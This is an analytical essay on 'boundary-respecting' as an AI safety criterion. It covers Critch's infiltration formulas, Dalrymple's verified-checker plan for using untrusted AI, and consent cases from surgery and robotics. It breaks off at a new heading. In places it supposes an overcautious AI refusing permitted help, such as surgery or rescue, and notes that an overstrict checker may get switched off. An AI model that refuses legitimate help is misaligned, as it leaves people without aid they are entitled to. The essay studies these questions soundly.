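# Objections to boundary-respecting as an AI safety criterion

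## What would it mean to judge an AI by whether it respects boundaries?

AI safety researchers look for ways to build AI systems that will not cause serious harm, including human extinction. They need an account of harm precise enough to build into a machine. The usual approach is to work out what people want and build a system that pursues it, but human wants are hard to write down, conflict with one another, and change. Some researchers have therefore proposed a narrower test, the boundary criterion, under which an AI counts as safe, or mostly safe, if it does not violate the boundaries of people and other protected beings.

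A boundary here is the part of the world that approximately separates the inside of a living system from everything outside it, in the sense that each affects the other mainly through the boundary. A person's boundary includes the skin, the senses and the muscles. The outside world normally affects a mind through sight, hearing and touch, and the mind normally affects the world through speech and movement. An AI that stabbed someone, or rewired their brain with an implant, would reach the inside by some other route.

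Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, set out the idea and its mathematics in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2022. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, took it up the same year as part of a plan for getting useful work out of dangerous AI. Chris Lakin, who posted as Chipmonk, collected and explained their work and pressed Dalrymple on what he meant. Nearly all of this work appeared in forum posts and comments, so the definitions differ slightly between writers, in ways that matter.

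### Why boundaries and not preferences

In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), Critch starts with examples of boundaries: a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. Each is a kind of layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, and Critch thinks the separation is more than the system's own opinion about where it ends. He does not count every rule or social norm as a boundary, but norms often protect boundaries. Where people expect to be asked before anyone touches them, for example, an employee who wants to hug his boss has to ask first, and asking is the accepted way to cross the boundary.

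Critch came to boundaries from bargaining theory, the part of game theory about how parties settle on one of the many deals they could make. The standard solutions need a "disagreement point", which is what each party gets if the talks collapse, and they treat it as a constant. Critch objects that it is constant only if something protects it. Walking away and going home is a real fallback only if the home will still be standing and unoccupied when you get there. If the other side can wreck the house during the negotiation, the fallback becomes one more thing to bargain over. So boundaries, and a general habit of respecting them, have to be in place before the parties' preferences can determine a deal.

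*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (Lakin, 2024) quotes Critch as saying that his goal is to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". An AI that wants to serve someone's preferences has to infer them, mostly from behaviour, whereas a boundary is supposed to show up in patterns of cause and information that different observers can check. Lakin gives the example of a bacterium. Respecting it probably means leaving its membrane intact, and nobody has to infer its preferences.

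Critch also suspects that such a norm might not be just a human quirk. When many living systems share a world, he thinks standard ways of respecting boundaries tend to emerge, because everyone can recognise a norm based on information and causation. He calls this speculation and thinks it could be made into a theorem, but he has not proved one. He also thinks that whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether certain boundaries hold, both those of the human body and mind and those around the territory and computer networks that civilisation runs on.

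### Screening off

The formal version needs some probability theory, none of it difficult.

Suppose a woman in a windowless room watches a camera feed of the street. Her thoughts are correlated with what happens on the street. When it rains, for example, she tends to think about umbrellas. But if an observer already knows everything on the feed and everything that was in her head a moment ago, other facts about the street, such as a puddle just out of shot, don't help the observer predict what she will think next. In statistical terms, her next thought is conditionally independent of the street, given the feed and her earlier state of mind.

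Mutual information measures the dependence between two variables as the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A lamp that lights up exactly when the coin lands heads shares 1 bit with the coin, while a lamp that flickers regardless of the coin shares 0. Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. It is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z.

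A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once their values are known, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. The term comes from the statistics of graphical models, where dots stand for variables and arrows for the influence of one on another. Lakin gives an everyday example in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023). Light strikes the eye and the eye signals the brain, so arrows run from light to eye and from eye to brain, but not from light to brain. Real blankets leak, as when viruses drift in and brain waves drift out, and Lakin describes people as constantly working to keep the leakage down. Researchers dispute whether Markov blankets pick out agents at all, which is a question about what the mathematics applies to.

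### Critch's definition

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) begins with the state of the entire world at one moment, in full detail, and assumes that each moment depends only on the one before. He then divides the state into parts:

- the viscera, V, which is the inside of the living system;
- the environment, E, which is the world outside it;
- the passive boundary, P, the features of the boundary that the environment mostly controls, which work as perceptions;
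- the active boundary, A, the features of the boundary that the viscera mostly control, which work as actions.

Together the parts have to account for everything and count nothing twice. They do not have to be separate regions of space.

Scott Garrabrant, whose work on agents Critch was building on, liked the post a great deal but doubted that the boundary splits cleanly into A and P. Critch replied that one could use the Shapley value (a standard formula for dividing credit among contributors) to score how much V and E each control each small feature of the boundary, then assign the feature to A or P accordingly. Garrabrant agreed that this would produce a split but was less sure that it would be a natural one, since some parts of a boundary seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither.

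With a perfect boundary, influence enters only through P and leaves only through A. The environment does not directly affect the viscera or the system's actions, and the viscera do not directly affect the environment or the system's perceptions. Critch measures departures from this ideal with two quantities. A prime marks the next time step, and Agg is some way of combining the values from all time steps into one number.

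Infiltration = Agg I( (V′, A′) ; E | V, A, P )

Exfiltration = Agg I( (P′, E′) ; V | A, P, E )

Suppose an observer knows everything about a person and their boundary right now, and wants to predict the person's next inner state and next actions. The infiltration at that step is how much the prediction would improve, in bits, if the observer also knew the state of the outside world. If P really is the only way in, the infiltration is zero. The formula includes the next actions, A′, because an outside force that jerked someone's arm without passing through their perceptions would be an intrusion even if it left their mind untouched.

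Exfiltration, the reverse of infiltration, measures how much a person's inner state helps to predict what happens outside them, beyond what their actions already reveal. A scanner that read thoughts directly from the brain would increase it. Lakin describes low exfiltration as privacy, and in 2023 he defined a boundary violation as infiltration alone.

When both quantities are zero, A and P together form an exact Markov blanket with separate channels for inward and outward influence. Critch expects real cases to be approximate, so his full name for a boundary is an "approximate directed Markov blanket". The direction matters because a safety criterion needs to distinguish an AI that intrudes on someone's mind from a person whose thoughts leak out. The definition of an ordinary Markov blanket stays the same if the inside and outside are swapped, so it can't make that distinction.

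### One bit, by different routes

Suppose a hidden device reads a fair random bit somewhere outside a person. The person's inner state, perceptions and actions give no clue to the bit. At the next time step, the device writes it directly into their inner state. An observer who knows only V, A and P can predict the written bit with no better than 50% accuracy, while one who also knows E can predict it with certainty. The infiltration at that step is therefore 1 bit.

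If the device copies correctly only 90% of the time and errs at random, knowing the outside bit leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty. The infiltration is the reduction from the original 1 bit, which is about 0.53 bits, only slightly more than half of what a perfect copy would carry.

Suppose instead that the bit appears on a screen in front of the person. The light reaches their eyes, which changes P, and at the next step their inner state changes in response. They end up with the whole bit in their head, as before, but the infiltration is zero because the observer already knew P when the inner state changed. The formula measures the route that information takes, but it does not measure how much arrives or what the information does once it is inside.

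Critch leaves the choice of Agg open, mentioning an average, a discounted average or a maximum, but that choice can determine whether the device is allowed. If the device fires perfectly once in a thousand steps and nothing else gets in, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits per step and the maximum is 1 bit. The device would therefore meet a ceiling of 0.01 bits under the average but exceed it under the maximum.

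An odder case would be a device that is certain to be present and always writes a 1 into the person's head, whatever happens outside. Mutual information measures dependence, and the 1 doesn't depend on anything that varies in the environment. Infiltration is therefore zero, even though the device has overwritten the person's memory.

### The decision rule

For Critch, a living system needs more than a separation between inside and outside, which even a thermos flask has. Its boundary and viscera must also work together to carry out a decision-making process that maintains the whole system, including that separation. He points out that such systems last, which is one reason the world has so many of them.

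Critch represents the process with a decision rule, a function that takes the current V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. He leaves out the environment, E, because the rule is meant to describe a system that decides based on what it perceives. The next V and A can in fact depend on E as well, so nearly every decision rule will be somewhat inaccurate. Critch calls the size of this inaccuracy the description error. One measure he suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly how much extra surprise a forecaster would experience by relying on the rule instead of the true probabilities.

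It follows that a decision rule can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. Under the Kullback–Leibler measure, infiltration at a given step, averaged over the situations that can arise, equals the description error of the best possible decision rule. With the perfect copying device, the best rule gives 50/50 odds for an outcome that is in fact certain, so its error is 1 bit. Infiltration can therefore also be read as the extent to which a person can no longer be described as someone who responds to what they perceive.

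None of this measures how well anyone decides. A man who reliably gambles away his wages may follow a decision rule that fits him very well. Critch says this explicitly, and it is a large part of the idea's appeal as a way to respect people without grading their choices. To survive, however, a system needs surroundings that stay hospitable as well as a well-fitting decision rule, and low infiltration does not secure such surroundings. Critch covers them with a matching "situation rule", which predicts the environment and the system's perceptions from the system's actions without reference to its inner state.

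Critch also uses the decision rule to distinguish crossings from violations. A crossing is any influence that bypasses the boundary's normal channels, and a violation is a crossing that the criterion should forbid. If a system's own decision rule opens the boundary, whatever comes through crosses it without violating it. Critch hopes for general "boundary protocols" to govern such openings, but nobody has yet formalized one.

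### Dalrymple's use of the idea

Critch offered a concept with many possible uses. Dalrymple had a particular job for it.

His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) is a plan for using powerful AI without having to trust it. People, with AI assistance, would build a mathematical model of the world that human experts can understand as they understand existing science. They would then write down what must not happen in the language of that model. AI systems would search for plans, and a formally verified checker would pass only those it could show, with high confidence, to obey the prohibitions. The scheme depends on the list of prohibitions, because a proof that a plan meets its specification gives little assurance of safety if the specification left out something lethal.

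Dalrymple did not think anyone could write down all of human value in time. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) he proposes to "specify the absence of a catastrophe" and perhaps a handful of limited constructive tasks, such as supplying clean water. The bet behind this is what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). Dalrymple states it in terms of features of a possible future, as the world-model would represent it over some finite stretch of time. Each feature is a score that is zero when all is well and negative otherwise. The hypothesis is that there exists a set of such features that

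- people can understand,
- would make existential safety highly probable if every score stayed near zero, and
- existing science and technology could in fact hold at zero, with high probability.

Dalrymple has used hearing as an analogy. Someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert will not deafen the audience if the sound level stays under 80 decibels, whether or not the concert is any good. He wants a similar property for civilisation, one that requires more than not killing everyone but less than everything humanity would endorse on full reflection. He said in 2022 that he was optimistic largely because Critch and Garrabrant had made progress on formalising boundaries. In a January 2023 comment, reprinted in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Dalrymple named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite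 target for AI, less ambitious and less idiosyncratic than "human values". By August 2023 his list of safety criteria for any plan that comes out of the box included "not violating the natural boundaries of humans", which is a weaker requirement than defending them.

Lakin's 2024 post described violating a boundary as "piercing" a membrane. A commenter asked what counted as piercing and gave seven test cases. Dalrymple replied in the same thread with a definition that differs subtly from Critch's.

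In a simplified causal model of a person, influence enters by perception and leaves by action. A second model has the same parts but allows arrows of any kind, including arrows that cross the boundary without going through perception or action. The second model will predict at least as well as the first, and the difference in their prediction error is the accuracy lost by treating the person as a bounded system. An AI's action pierces the boundary if it makes that loss greater than it would have been had the AI not acted.

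The commenter's cases show how this works. Ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary, even if it distracts the listener, because the bounded model predicts that people hear sound through their ears, but a noise loud enough to injure does. Withholding a cure from a dying person definitely does not pierce a boundary, Dalrymple writes, since failing to help has no counterfactual impact. Encasing someone in their house with concrete probably does, although nothing touches them. People can typically walk out of the door and down the street, and a model of a person includes that ability, so its predictions fail once the concrete sets. Pouring more concrete around someone who is already trapped does not pierce a boundary, because it makes the predictions no worse.

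Dalrymple's approach is close to Critch's. If each model is scored by the surprisal of what happens, and the bounded model is the best of its kind, then the difference between the models' scores is infiltration, computed on simplified variables. Critch insists that his own variables describe literally everything, whereas Dalrymple's boundaries exist in an abstraction of the physical world, so a stray photon that makes no difference at that level need not count. Dalrymple's answers also suggest that the bounded model is fixed in advance by how people typically work, and not refitted to whatever has been done to them. If so, his approach can detect the device that writes a 1 into someone's head every time. The device's infiltration is zero, but a model of a typical person would keep making wrong predictions about that person. This approach requires somebody to specify what a typical person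 is like.

### How much the criterion is meant to do

In February 2024 Lakin asked Dalrymple what he wanted from boundaries, and the two published the exchange as *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). Lakin put four claims to him.

1. The boundaries in question are those around moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for their own sake), chiefly humans, and to some degree animals and plants, perhaps also nations and institutions.
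2. Locating the important boundaries and somehow protecting them would achieve a lot of what "safety" in AI safety should mean, but not all of it.
3. This might actually be possible, for instance with Markov blankets as the means of locating them.
4. Protecting boundaries will not be enough. Designers will probably have to specify other things separately, such as clean water, clean air and a manageably small set of further requirements.

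Dalrymple accepted the first claim "to first order", adding that the concept might also help an AI to model the world at several scales, and he fully agreed with the other three. He wrote that his ultimate goal was to formalise prohibitions on doing harm, on disrespecting people's autonomy and, most ambitiously, on excluding humans from cooperation, a division he took from the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity. He also pointed out that the existing mathematical definition assumes one universal clock ticking in discrete steps, which he called clearly inadequate.

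The fourth claim is that respecting boundaries provides what Lakin calls bare minimum safety. He distinguishes this from full alignment, which would mean an AI that reliably does what is good for people. On his account, a person whose boundary holds stays safe and keeps control of what is inside it, but this does not ensure good outcomes in the world outside. Lakin had once suggested more, that most or perhaps all active harm from AI could be described as a forceful violation of the causal separation between people and their environment. He later removed that passage from his 2023 post, and by 2024 he expected the absence of piercing to capture only "a good chunk" of what safety should mean.

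Dalrymple has since changed course. In March 2024 he added a note to the Open Agency Architecture post saying it was largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, the programme he went on to run at the UK research funder ARIA. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme was redirected towards general tools for mathematical assurance. He has now left ARIA. According to the notes to a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he has given up on the premise that the world would coordinate on using AI safely. He is also far less worried about the AI itself. In a January 2026 dialogue, Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he argues that the systems now being developed will probably converge on good values, and puts the remaining risk at 5–8%. He changed his mind about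 politics and about what AI systems are turning out to be like, which doesn't bear on whether boundaries make a good criterion.

Objections to the criterion have to be judged against the modest aim of getting humanity through a dangerous period alive. According to one account of Dalrymple's plan, excerpted in Lakin's compilation, he concedes that it probably could not be used to stop people dying of cancer. A tumour grows inside the Markov blanket, and going in after it would conflict with preserving the boundary. The plan could still protect people from violence and pandemics. The cancer case would be a devastating objection to a plan for full alignment, but it counts for much less against this more limited proposal.

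Other failures would count heavily against the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It implies that people very probably survive if the boundaries hold and a short list of extra conditions is met. A route to mass death that left every boundary intact and met every condition would refute that version of the hypothesis. The hypothesis also includes feasibility, which an overly strict rule would undermine. If running a power station or breathing out in a crowded room already breaks the rule, no useful plan can pass the checker, and whoever is in charge will loosen the rule or switch the checker off.

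## Can consent tell a welcome crossing from a violation?

A patient with a cancerous tumour agrees to let a surgeon remove it. The scalpel cuts through the skin and changes the inside of the body by a route other than perception. This is a clear boundary crossing, and the patient wants it. Dalrymple raises the case himself in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. He writes that unless the theory gives patients some way to open their own boundaries, an overzealous protector would stop the scalpel at the skin and they could do nothing about it.

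This problem is worse if the AI defends boundaries instead of only respecting them. An AI that only respects boundaries would refuse to operate, but the patient could still go to a human surgeon. An AI that defends boundaries would stop the human surgeon as well, and Dalrymple once named defending boundaries as his favourite target. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) reports his concession about cancer, which comes from the same difficulty. Even his hope that the plan would work against pandemics looks optimistic, since most vaccines are injected through the skin. An AI bound by the criterion could filter the air but could not vaccinate anyone unless it could recognise consent.

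Critch's measure of infiltration does not distinguish a welcome crossing from a violation. Suppose a patient has agreed to join a clinical trial, and a computer outside the operating theatre picks one of two surgical procedures at random. The patient's insides then depend on a fair random bit from the environment, which counts as 1 bit of infiltration. A mugger who tosses a coin to decide which side to stab also causes 1 bit. Telling the patient beforehand which procedure to expect lowers the figure, because the plan is now in the patient's memory and an observer who knows the patient's inner state can predict the cut. But a kidnapper who announces which finger he will cut off lowers it in the same way.

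### Opening from the inside

Critch answers that the owner of a boundary can open it. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he imagines two paramecia, single-celled pond creatures, called Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary so that the two can swap DNA. If Bailey's own rule keeps running and opens Bailey's boundary too, the DNA crosses without violating Bailey's boundary. If Alex instead dissolved Bailey's membrane with an enzyme, the same DNA might get in without Bailey's rule playing any part.

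Critch connects this with human autonomy, the ability to make one's own decisions. He treats science as a highly intelligent non-human institution, and points to the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of the ethics of research on human subjects, as one of the most direct accounts of how such an institution should treat people.

The mathematics does not yet capture the consent in the story. At the first step, Bailey senses Alex and opens up. Bailey's decision rule predicts this, so there is no infiltration. At the next step, Alex's DNA arrives, and Bailey's inner state depends on something that was in the environment a moment earlier, which counts as infiltration. The formula does not include the fact that the first step permitted the second. A boundary protocol would have to add that link, and the obvious way is to excuse whatever comes in through an opening that the system's own decision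 rule has made.

Viruses are a problem for that rule. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* points out that a cell generally lets viruses in, rather than having them tear their way in. Many viruses carry proteins that fit the receptors on the cell's surface, and the cell then swallows what has docked there, much as it swallows nutrients. In Critch's terms, the docking is a perception and the swallowing is an action, and the decision rule has worked as it usually does. The commenter could not distinguish the virus from the nutrient without referring to preferences, which Critch and Lakin wanted to avoid.

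Critch's definition might help here, because it requires a living system's decisions to keep the system going, including the decision rule itself. A cell that takes in sugar carries on as before, while a cell that takes in a virus starts copying the virus and often bursts, so its old decision rule no longer describes it. A protocol could therefore excuse the opening of a boundary only if the old decision rule still describes the system afterwards. This test would separate the virus from the sugar without referring to preferences.

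As an account of consent, though, the protocol would permit some violations and rule out some welcome crossings. It would permit tricking someone into giving up a kidney, because the victim usually lives on with their decision rule intact. It would also rule out helping someone die, however clear and settled their request. A commenter on the Dalrymple dialogue asked whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries rest on the continuation of life, and on this version it is. Survival may be the best available stand-in for a cell's consent, but people can say what they are agreeing to.

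### What valid consent requires

Medical ethicists have worked on this question for decades. According to Nir Eyal's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing something to them under a certain description. The consent is valid only if the person is capable of making the decision, has the relevant information, and agrees voluntarily. It covers only the act as described, and the person can withdraw it.

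Another reference article, *Informed Consent*, gives a longer list from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who distinguish deciding in favour of a plan from authorising it. A cell that swallows a virus has at most decided to do so, without authorising anything, but Critch's decision rule does not distinguish the two.

A consent protocol needs a minimum standard of capacity to take in facts, weigh them and reach a decision, which means grading how people decide, if only as pass or fail. Critch's definition of a living system sets no such standard. Every living system in his sense has a decision rule, including a toddler and a delirious patient, and he says explicitly that a rule can fit well without being any good. When a patient falls below the standard, doctors turn to an advance directive (instructions the patient wrote earlier) or to a proxy, so the protocol also needs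 a way for someone else, or the patient's earlier self, to open the boundary. Capacity also comes and goes by degrees. A commenter on Critch's post asked how the theory would handle a baby who gradually acquires boundaries and a dying person who loses them over years.

Doctors also have to decide how much to tell the patient, and Eyal lists three legal standards for this. One requires doctors to tell patients what the profession customarily mentions, another what a reasonable patient would want to know, and the third what this particular patient would find relevant, however unusual their view of what matters. The third comes closest to respecting the individual, but it also requires the most knowledge of their values.

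Philosophers disagree about how much of this the patient has to understand. According to its abstract, *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a competent person who agrees voluntarily must also understand what she is authorising. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person does not understand everything that the researcher or doctor ought to disclose. They begin with a case from 1963, in which three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. The patients accepted the injection much as a cell lets in a virus. Their decision rules were working normally, but they were wrong about what was in the syringe.

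To catch this, a formal definition would have to compare a belief with the fact it is about. Critch's variables contain both, since together they describe the entire world. The belief is somewhere in the viscera, and the syringe is in the environment. But his formalism doesn't mark any part of the viscera as being *about* a part of the environment. Someone would have to add a theory of what mental states represent, which is a much bigger task than measuring mutual information.

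Boundaries look more useful for judging whether consent is voluntary. A robber who says "hand it over or I'll stab you" does not infiltrate the victim, since the threat arrives by ear and the victim complies through their own decision rule. But he is threatening a boundary violation if the victim refuses. A protocol could void any opening that someone makes to avert a violation, without needing a list of anyone's preferences. This rule would miss other kinds of pressure. Eyal mentions a patient who agrees to give up a kidney only because of coercion by the family, and notes that people widely recognise reasons not to rely on such consent. If the family threatens only to cut off money or affection, it has not threatened to cross any boundary. Consent obtained by manipulation is harder still to judge, because the verdict depends on what counts as a violation when the influence comes through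 the senses.

What a person consents to depends on how the act is described. In one of Eyal's examples, a man lets a physician touch his testicles to examine him for cancer. If the physician made the same movements for his own gratification, the man would not have consented to that act, although the flow of information into him might be identical. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that medical consent is limited because the patient agrees to a specific procedure with known risks, by identifiable practitioners, within a set period. AI systems involve many actors and stages, so these limits are much harder to state.

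Consent also has to remain revocable. A patient can agree repeatedly and then change their mind, and the intervention is then normally impermissible, even if the doctors recommend it and others would benefit. Participants in medical research can also withdraw at any point. So a protocol has to check that someone consented to a crossing and give them a way to withdraw that consent, and someone has to keep watching for a withdrawal for as long as the crossing lasts.

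An AI would have to check the patient's capacity and understanding by asking questions and listening to the answers, as doctors do, because scanning the patient's brain would be exfiltration, which is itself a crossing. Eyal notes that medical consent requires some outward expression, which can range from a signature to not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe, though whether the consent counts also depends on what the person understands and wants. An AI could observe the outward expression through the person's normal channel of action, but it would have to infer their understanding and wishes.

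### Monday's signature and Tuesday's tumour

Suppose a scan shows a tumour in a woman's colon. On Monday she hears the options, asks questions and signs a form agreeing to its removal. So far, others have influenced her only through her perception, and she has influenced them only through her actions, so no one has crossed her boundary. On Tuesday the anaesthetist puts her under, and the surgeon opens her abdomen and finds a second tumour, on her liver, which the scan missed.

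The formalism has a problem even before the question of the liver arises. Critch's decision rule takes the patient's current viscera, actions and perceptions, but on Tuesday morning she is unconscious and isn't opening or closing her boundary. If only her present decisions can open it, then removing the first tumour is a violation too, and so is every other operation under general anaesthetic. The paramecium example doesn't settle this, because Bailey's decision rule had to keep operating for the exchange to be acceptable, whereas the woman agreed to have hers suspended.

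A person can be violated even while unconscious and making no decisions that could be overridden. In Eyal's example, a surgeon who takes advantage of the anaesthetic to carry out an experimental procedure grossly violates the patient's consent, although the patient is not doing anything that the surgeon could interfere with.

The woman's decision on Monday therefore has to govern the crossing on Tuesday, so there must be a record of it. Her memory is part of her viscera, and an AI can't consult it without exfiltration or waking her up. The signed form is in a hospital file, which is part of the environment. So whether the surgeon's cut counts as a violation depends partly on a document outside the patient and on whether anyone has altered it, and neither infiltration nor exfiltration covers this dependence.

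The consent form may allow the surgeon to remove any other growth he finds, in which case it covers the second tumour. If it doesn't, he could close the wound, wait for the woman to wake up and ask her. Waiting is the cautious choice, but if she agrees to the removal, she will need another anaesthetic and another incision. An AI minimising the total amount of crossing might therefore cut now, while one that treated every unauthorised crossing as forbidden would wait and accept the additional crossings later, because she would have agreed to them.

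The surgeon could also ask a proxy, if she has appointed one, or he could presume her consent. Eyal distinguishes two things that people mean by this. One is that she has presumably consented already, which is false here because nobody asked her about her liver. The other is that she presumably would consent if she were able to decide, and that may well be true. But to establish it, an AI has to predict what she would choose, and then it is back to inferring preferences. Most patients would probably say yes. She might be one of those who would say no, perhaps because she dreads a long recovery. (Whether an emergency would justify cutting without any consent is a separate question, about rescue.)

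Waiting seems the right default for a criterion that aims only at bare minimum safety. It would make the AI a worse surgeon than a sensible human, who might reasonably judge that the woman would be furious to wake up with the second tumour still there. But the opposite default would let the AI operate on anyone whose agreement it could predict.

### The nearest thing to a protocol

In the 2024 dialogue, Dalrymple said that Critch's full vision of boundary protocols, if it worked out, would be "strictly superior" to his own use of boundaries. But he couldn't see how to fill in the mathematics, and hoped Critch could at least indicate how, perhaps with help from participants in an upcoming workshop. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal boundary protocol in Critch's sense.

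People have worked on machine-readable consent for other reasons, mainly because software agents now act on behalf of their users. *Anumati* (2026) offers a formal model of consent for agents that accept the terms of the online services they call. Under an American uniform law on electronic transactions, a contract made by an electronic agent can bind a human who doesn't know about it. But the model covers consent between programs, and a surgical robot could not use it to determine whether it may cut. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, explains why the usual model of consent fails for agents. Usually a person agrees to an action, the action happens and the consent is used up. With an agent, a single request can lead to many further actions by other services and agents, some of which affect bystanders who never agreed to anything.

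The closest attempt for physical acts comes from robotics. Mehmet Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, looks at what happens when a person consents to one robot's help and that robot passes the job to another. He proposes to write each consent down as a list of six items:

- the person consenting,
- the types of action they allow,
- where the actions may take place, including which regions of the body,
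- the start and end times,
- anything they have explicitly excluded, and
- whether the robot may pass the permission on, with "no" as the default.

He then scores the risk of relying on the consent. The score is a weighted sum of four quantities, each scaled between 0 and 1: how irreversible the action is, how much time has passed, how many hand-offs there have been, and how ambiguous the original permission was.

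In Haklidir's worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. Three hours later, a different robot, at the end of a chain of hand-offs, is about to give the patient a pill. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4, while elapsed time, chain depth and ambiguity have weights of 0.2 each. Irreversibility is 0.6, three hours out of a permitted eight gives 0.375, a chain depth of three out of a permitted five gives 0.6, and Haklidir sets ambiguity at 0.3. The weighted total is 0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495, which exceeds his threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask again. Moving a pillow scores only 0.215 and can go ahead.

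For irreversible acts, Haklidir's system requires fresh consent directly from a human every time, whatever the score. He gives a surgical incision as an example. Applied to the woman on the operating table, his system easily detects that the liver is outside the region she agreed to. He also measures "scope creep", the share of what the robots are now authorised to do that falls outside the original consent. If her form covers one of two otherwise similar removals, the creep is 0.5. But the robot must then ask her again, and she is unconscious. Read strictly, the rule would block even the agreed removal unless she had renewed her consent just before the anaesthetic.

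Haklidir acknowledges that this is far from a working system. He calls the notation "conceptual scaffolding", and the weights and threshold still need empirical work. The system assumes that the original consent was free, so it cannot detect coercion, and it does not yet model withdrawal. Asking too often would also teach people to agree without reading. His record has no separate entry for the purpose of an act or for whether the person understood it. He has mostly captured scope, which seems to be the easiest of the conditions to write down. His scheme does not use infiltration or Markov blankets, so it would have to be used alongside Critch's mathematics.

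### Is the boundary still doing any work?

Consent explains why surgery is acceptable and mugging is not, though both cross a person's boundary. If consent alone separates welcome crossings from violations, designers could build a theory of consent into the AI directly and leave out the Markov blankets used to define boundaries.

A commenter on Lakin's 2024 post made this objection with a different argument. The commenter argued that a membrane drawn tightly around a person leaves easy ways to torture or destroy them without piercing it. If the membrane is wide enough to keep them safe, other people will have to pierce it constantly to go about their lives. The only way to permit that is to say that everyone has implicitly agreed to it, and then, according to the commenter, the membrane serves no purpose.

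A similar worry arises in medical ethics, where some philosophers explain the need for consent by saying that people own themselves. Eyal replies that if self-ownership just means having the final say within the relevant sphere, it restates part of the consent requirement without justifying it.

Consent alone can't distinguish welcome crossings from violations, because people don't have a veto over everything they object to. Eyal gives the example of a patient on an organ waiting list who demands the next available organ and autonomously refuses to wait in line. The hospital can still give the organ to the person ahead of her. We have to determine whose agreement is needed, and for what, before anyone's refusal can matter.

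Robert Nozick starts with the boundary in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), his defence of a minimal state. He imagines a line around each person in moral space, and writes that "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings". For John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher on whom Nozick draws, natural rights determine where the line runs. On Critch's approach, cause and information would determine at least part of it. This gives sensible answers for surgery. The scalpel enters the woman's body, so the consent must be hers, and her husband can't give it just because he wants her to have the operation. It also begins to answer the survey's question about bystanders, since an agent would need the agreement of everyone whose boundary its actions cross, including people who had never dealt with it.

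The boundary also provides a default when nobody has said anything, which is not to cross it. Eyal points out that a "no" to an intervention in the body often counts even when the person lacks the capacity or information to give a valid "yes". Valid consent requires more than refusal does, and this asymmetry is very useful for preventing catastrophes. An attack by armed drones would cross the boundaries of thousands of people who had never agreed to it, and even a crude consent protocol would forbid it. The difficult cases about capacity and understanding mostly affect whether an AI can be useful in medicine.

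This reply works only where the boundary is in the right place, and infiltration doesn't always put it there. Eyal asks about a magic wand that cures an unwilling patient without cutting the skin, and so perhaps without committing battery. Infiltration correctly counts this as a crossing, since the wand changes the inside of the body without going through perception. But a man given a testicular examination without consent feels it through his skin, a normal channel of perception, so the infiltration can be zero. It can also be zero when a doctor looks at a mole on his cheek from across a desk, which hardly needs consent. Critch's formula therefore can't explain why the examination is a serious wrong and the look is not. Someone would have to add rules about touch separately, probably from the social norms that Critch says often protect boundaries.

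So the objection that consent makes the boundary redundant fails, but the boundary doesn't identify everything that needs consent. Lakin accepts that consent removes the problem in the surgeon's case, but says that in many other cases it does not cancel a violation. He doesn't list them. If he means consent given under threat or in ignorance, the usual conditions for valid consent already exclude it. He may instead mean that even valid consent is sometimes not enough, which would be a more interesting claim.

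Locke held that people have no right to kill themselves and so cannot give anyone else permission to kill them. Nozick thought people could consent to anything being done to them, unless they had an obligation to a third party not to allow it. Critch's theory could support limits on consent in a few cases, because it says a living system's decisions have to preserve its ability to keep deciding. For example, a person might agree, with full understanding, to a brain implant that will make them accept whatever an AI proposes from then on. They could never again meaningfully withdraw their consent. A protocol could refuse that kind of consent and still allow surgery. It would be harder to justify refusing the implant while allowing euthanasia, because euthanasia also ends a person's ability to decide, and nothing in the mathematics distinguishes the two.

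## May an AI cross a boundary without consent to rescue someone or stop an attack?

Suppose a lorry hits a cyclist, and she reaches hospital unconscious and bleeding into her abdomen. She will die within an hour unless a surgeon operates, so the surgeon cannot wait for her to wake up and consent. Surgeons cross boundaries without consent in cases like this every day, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop.

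An AI that may never cross a boundary without consent would have to let the cyclist die. It would also have to let a gunman keep shooting people in a school. The cyclist herself benefits from the crossing, but the AI would cross the gunman's boundary only to protect other people's, which is harder to reconcile with a theory about respecting boundaries.

### People who cannot answer

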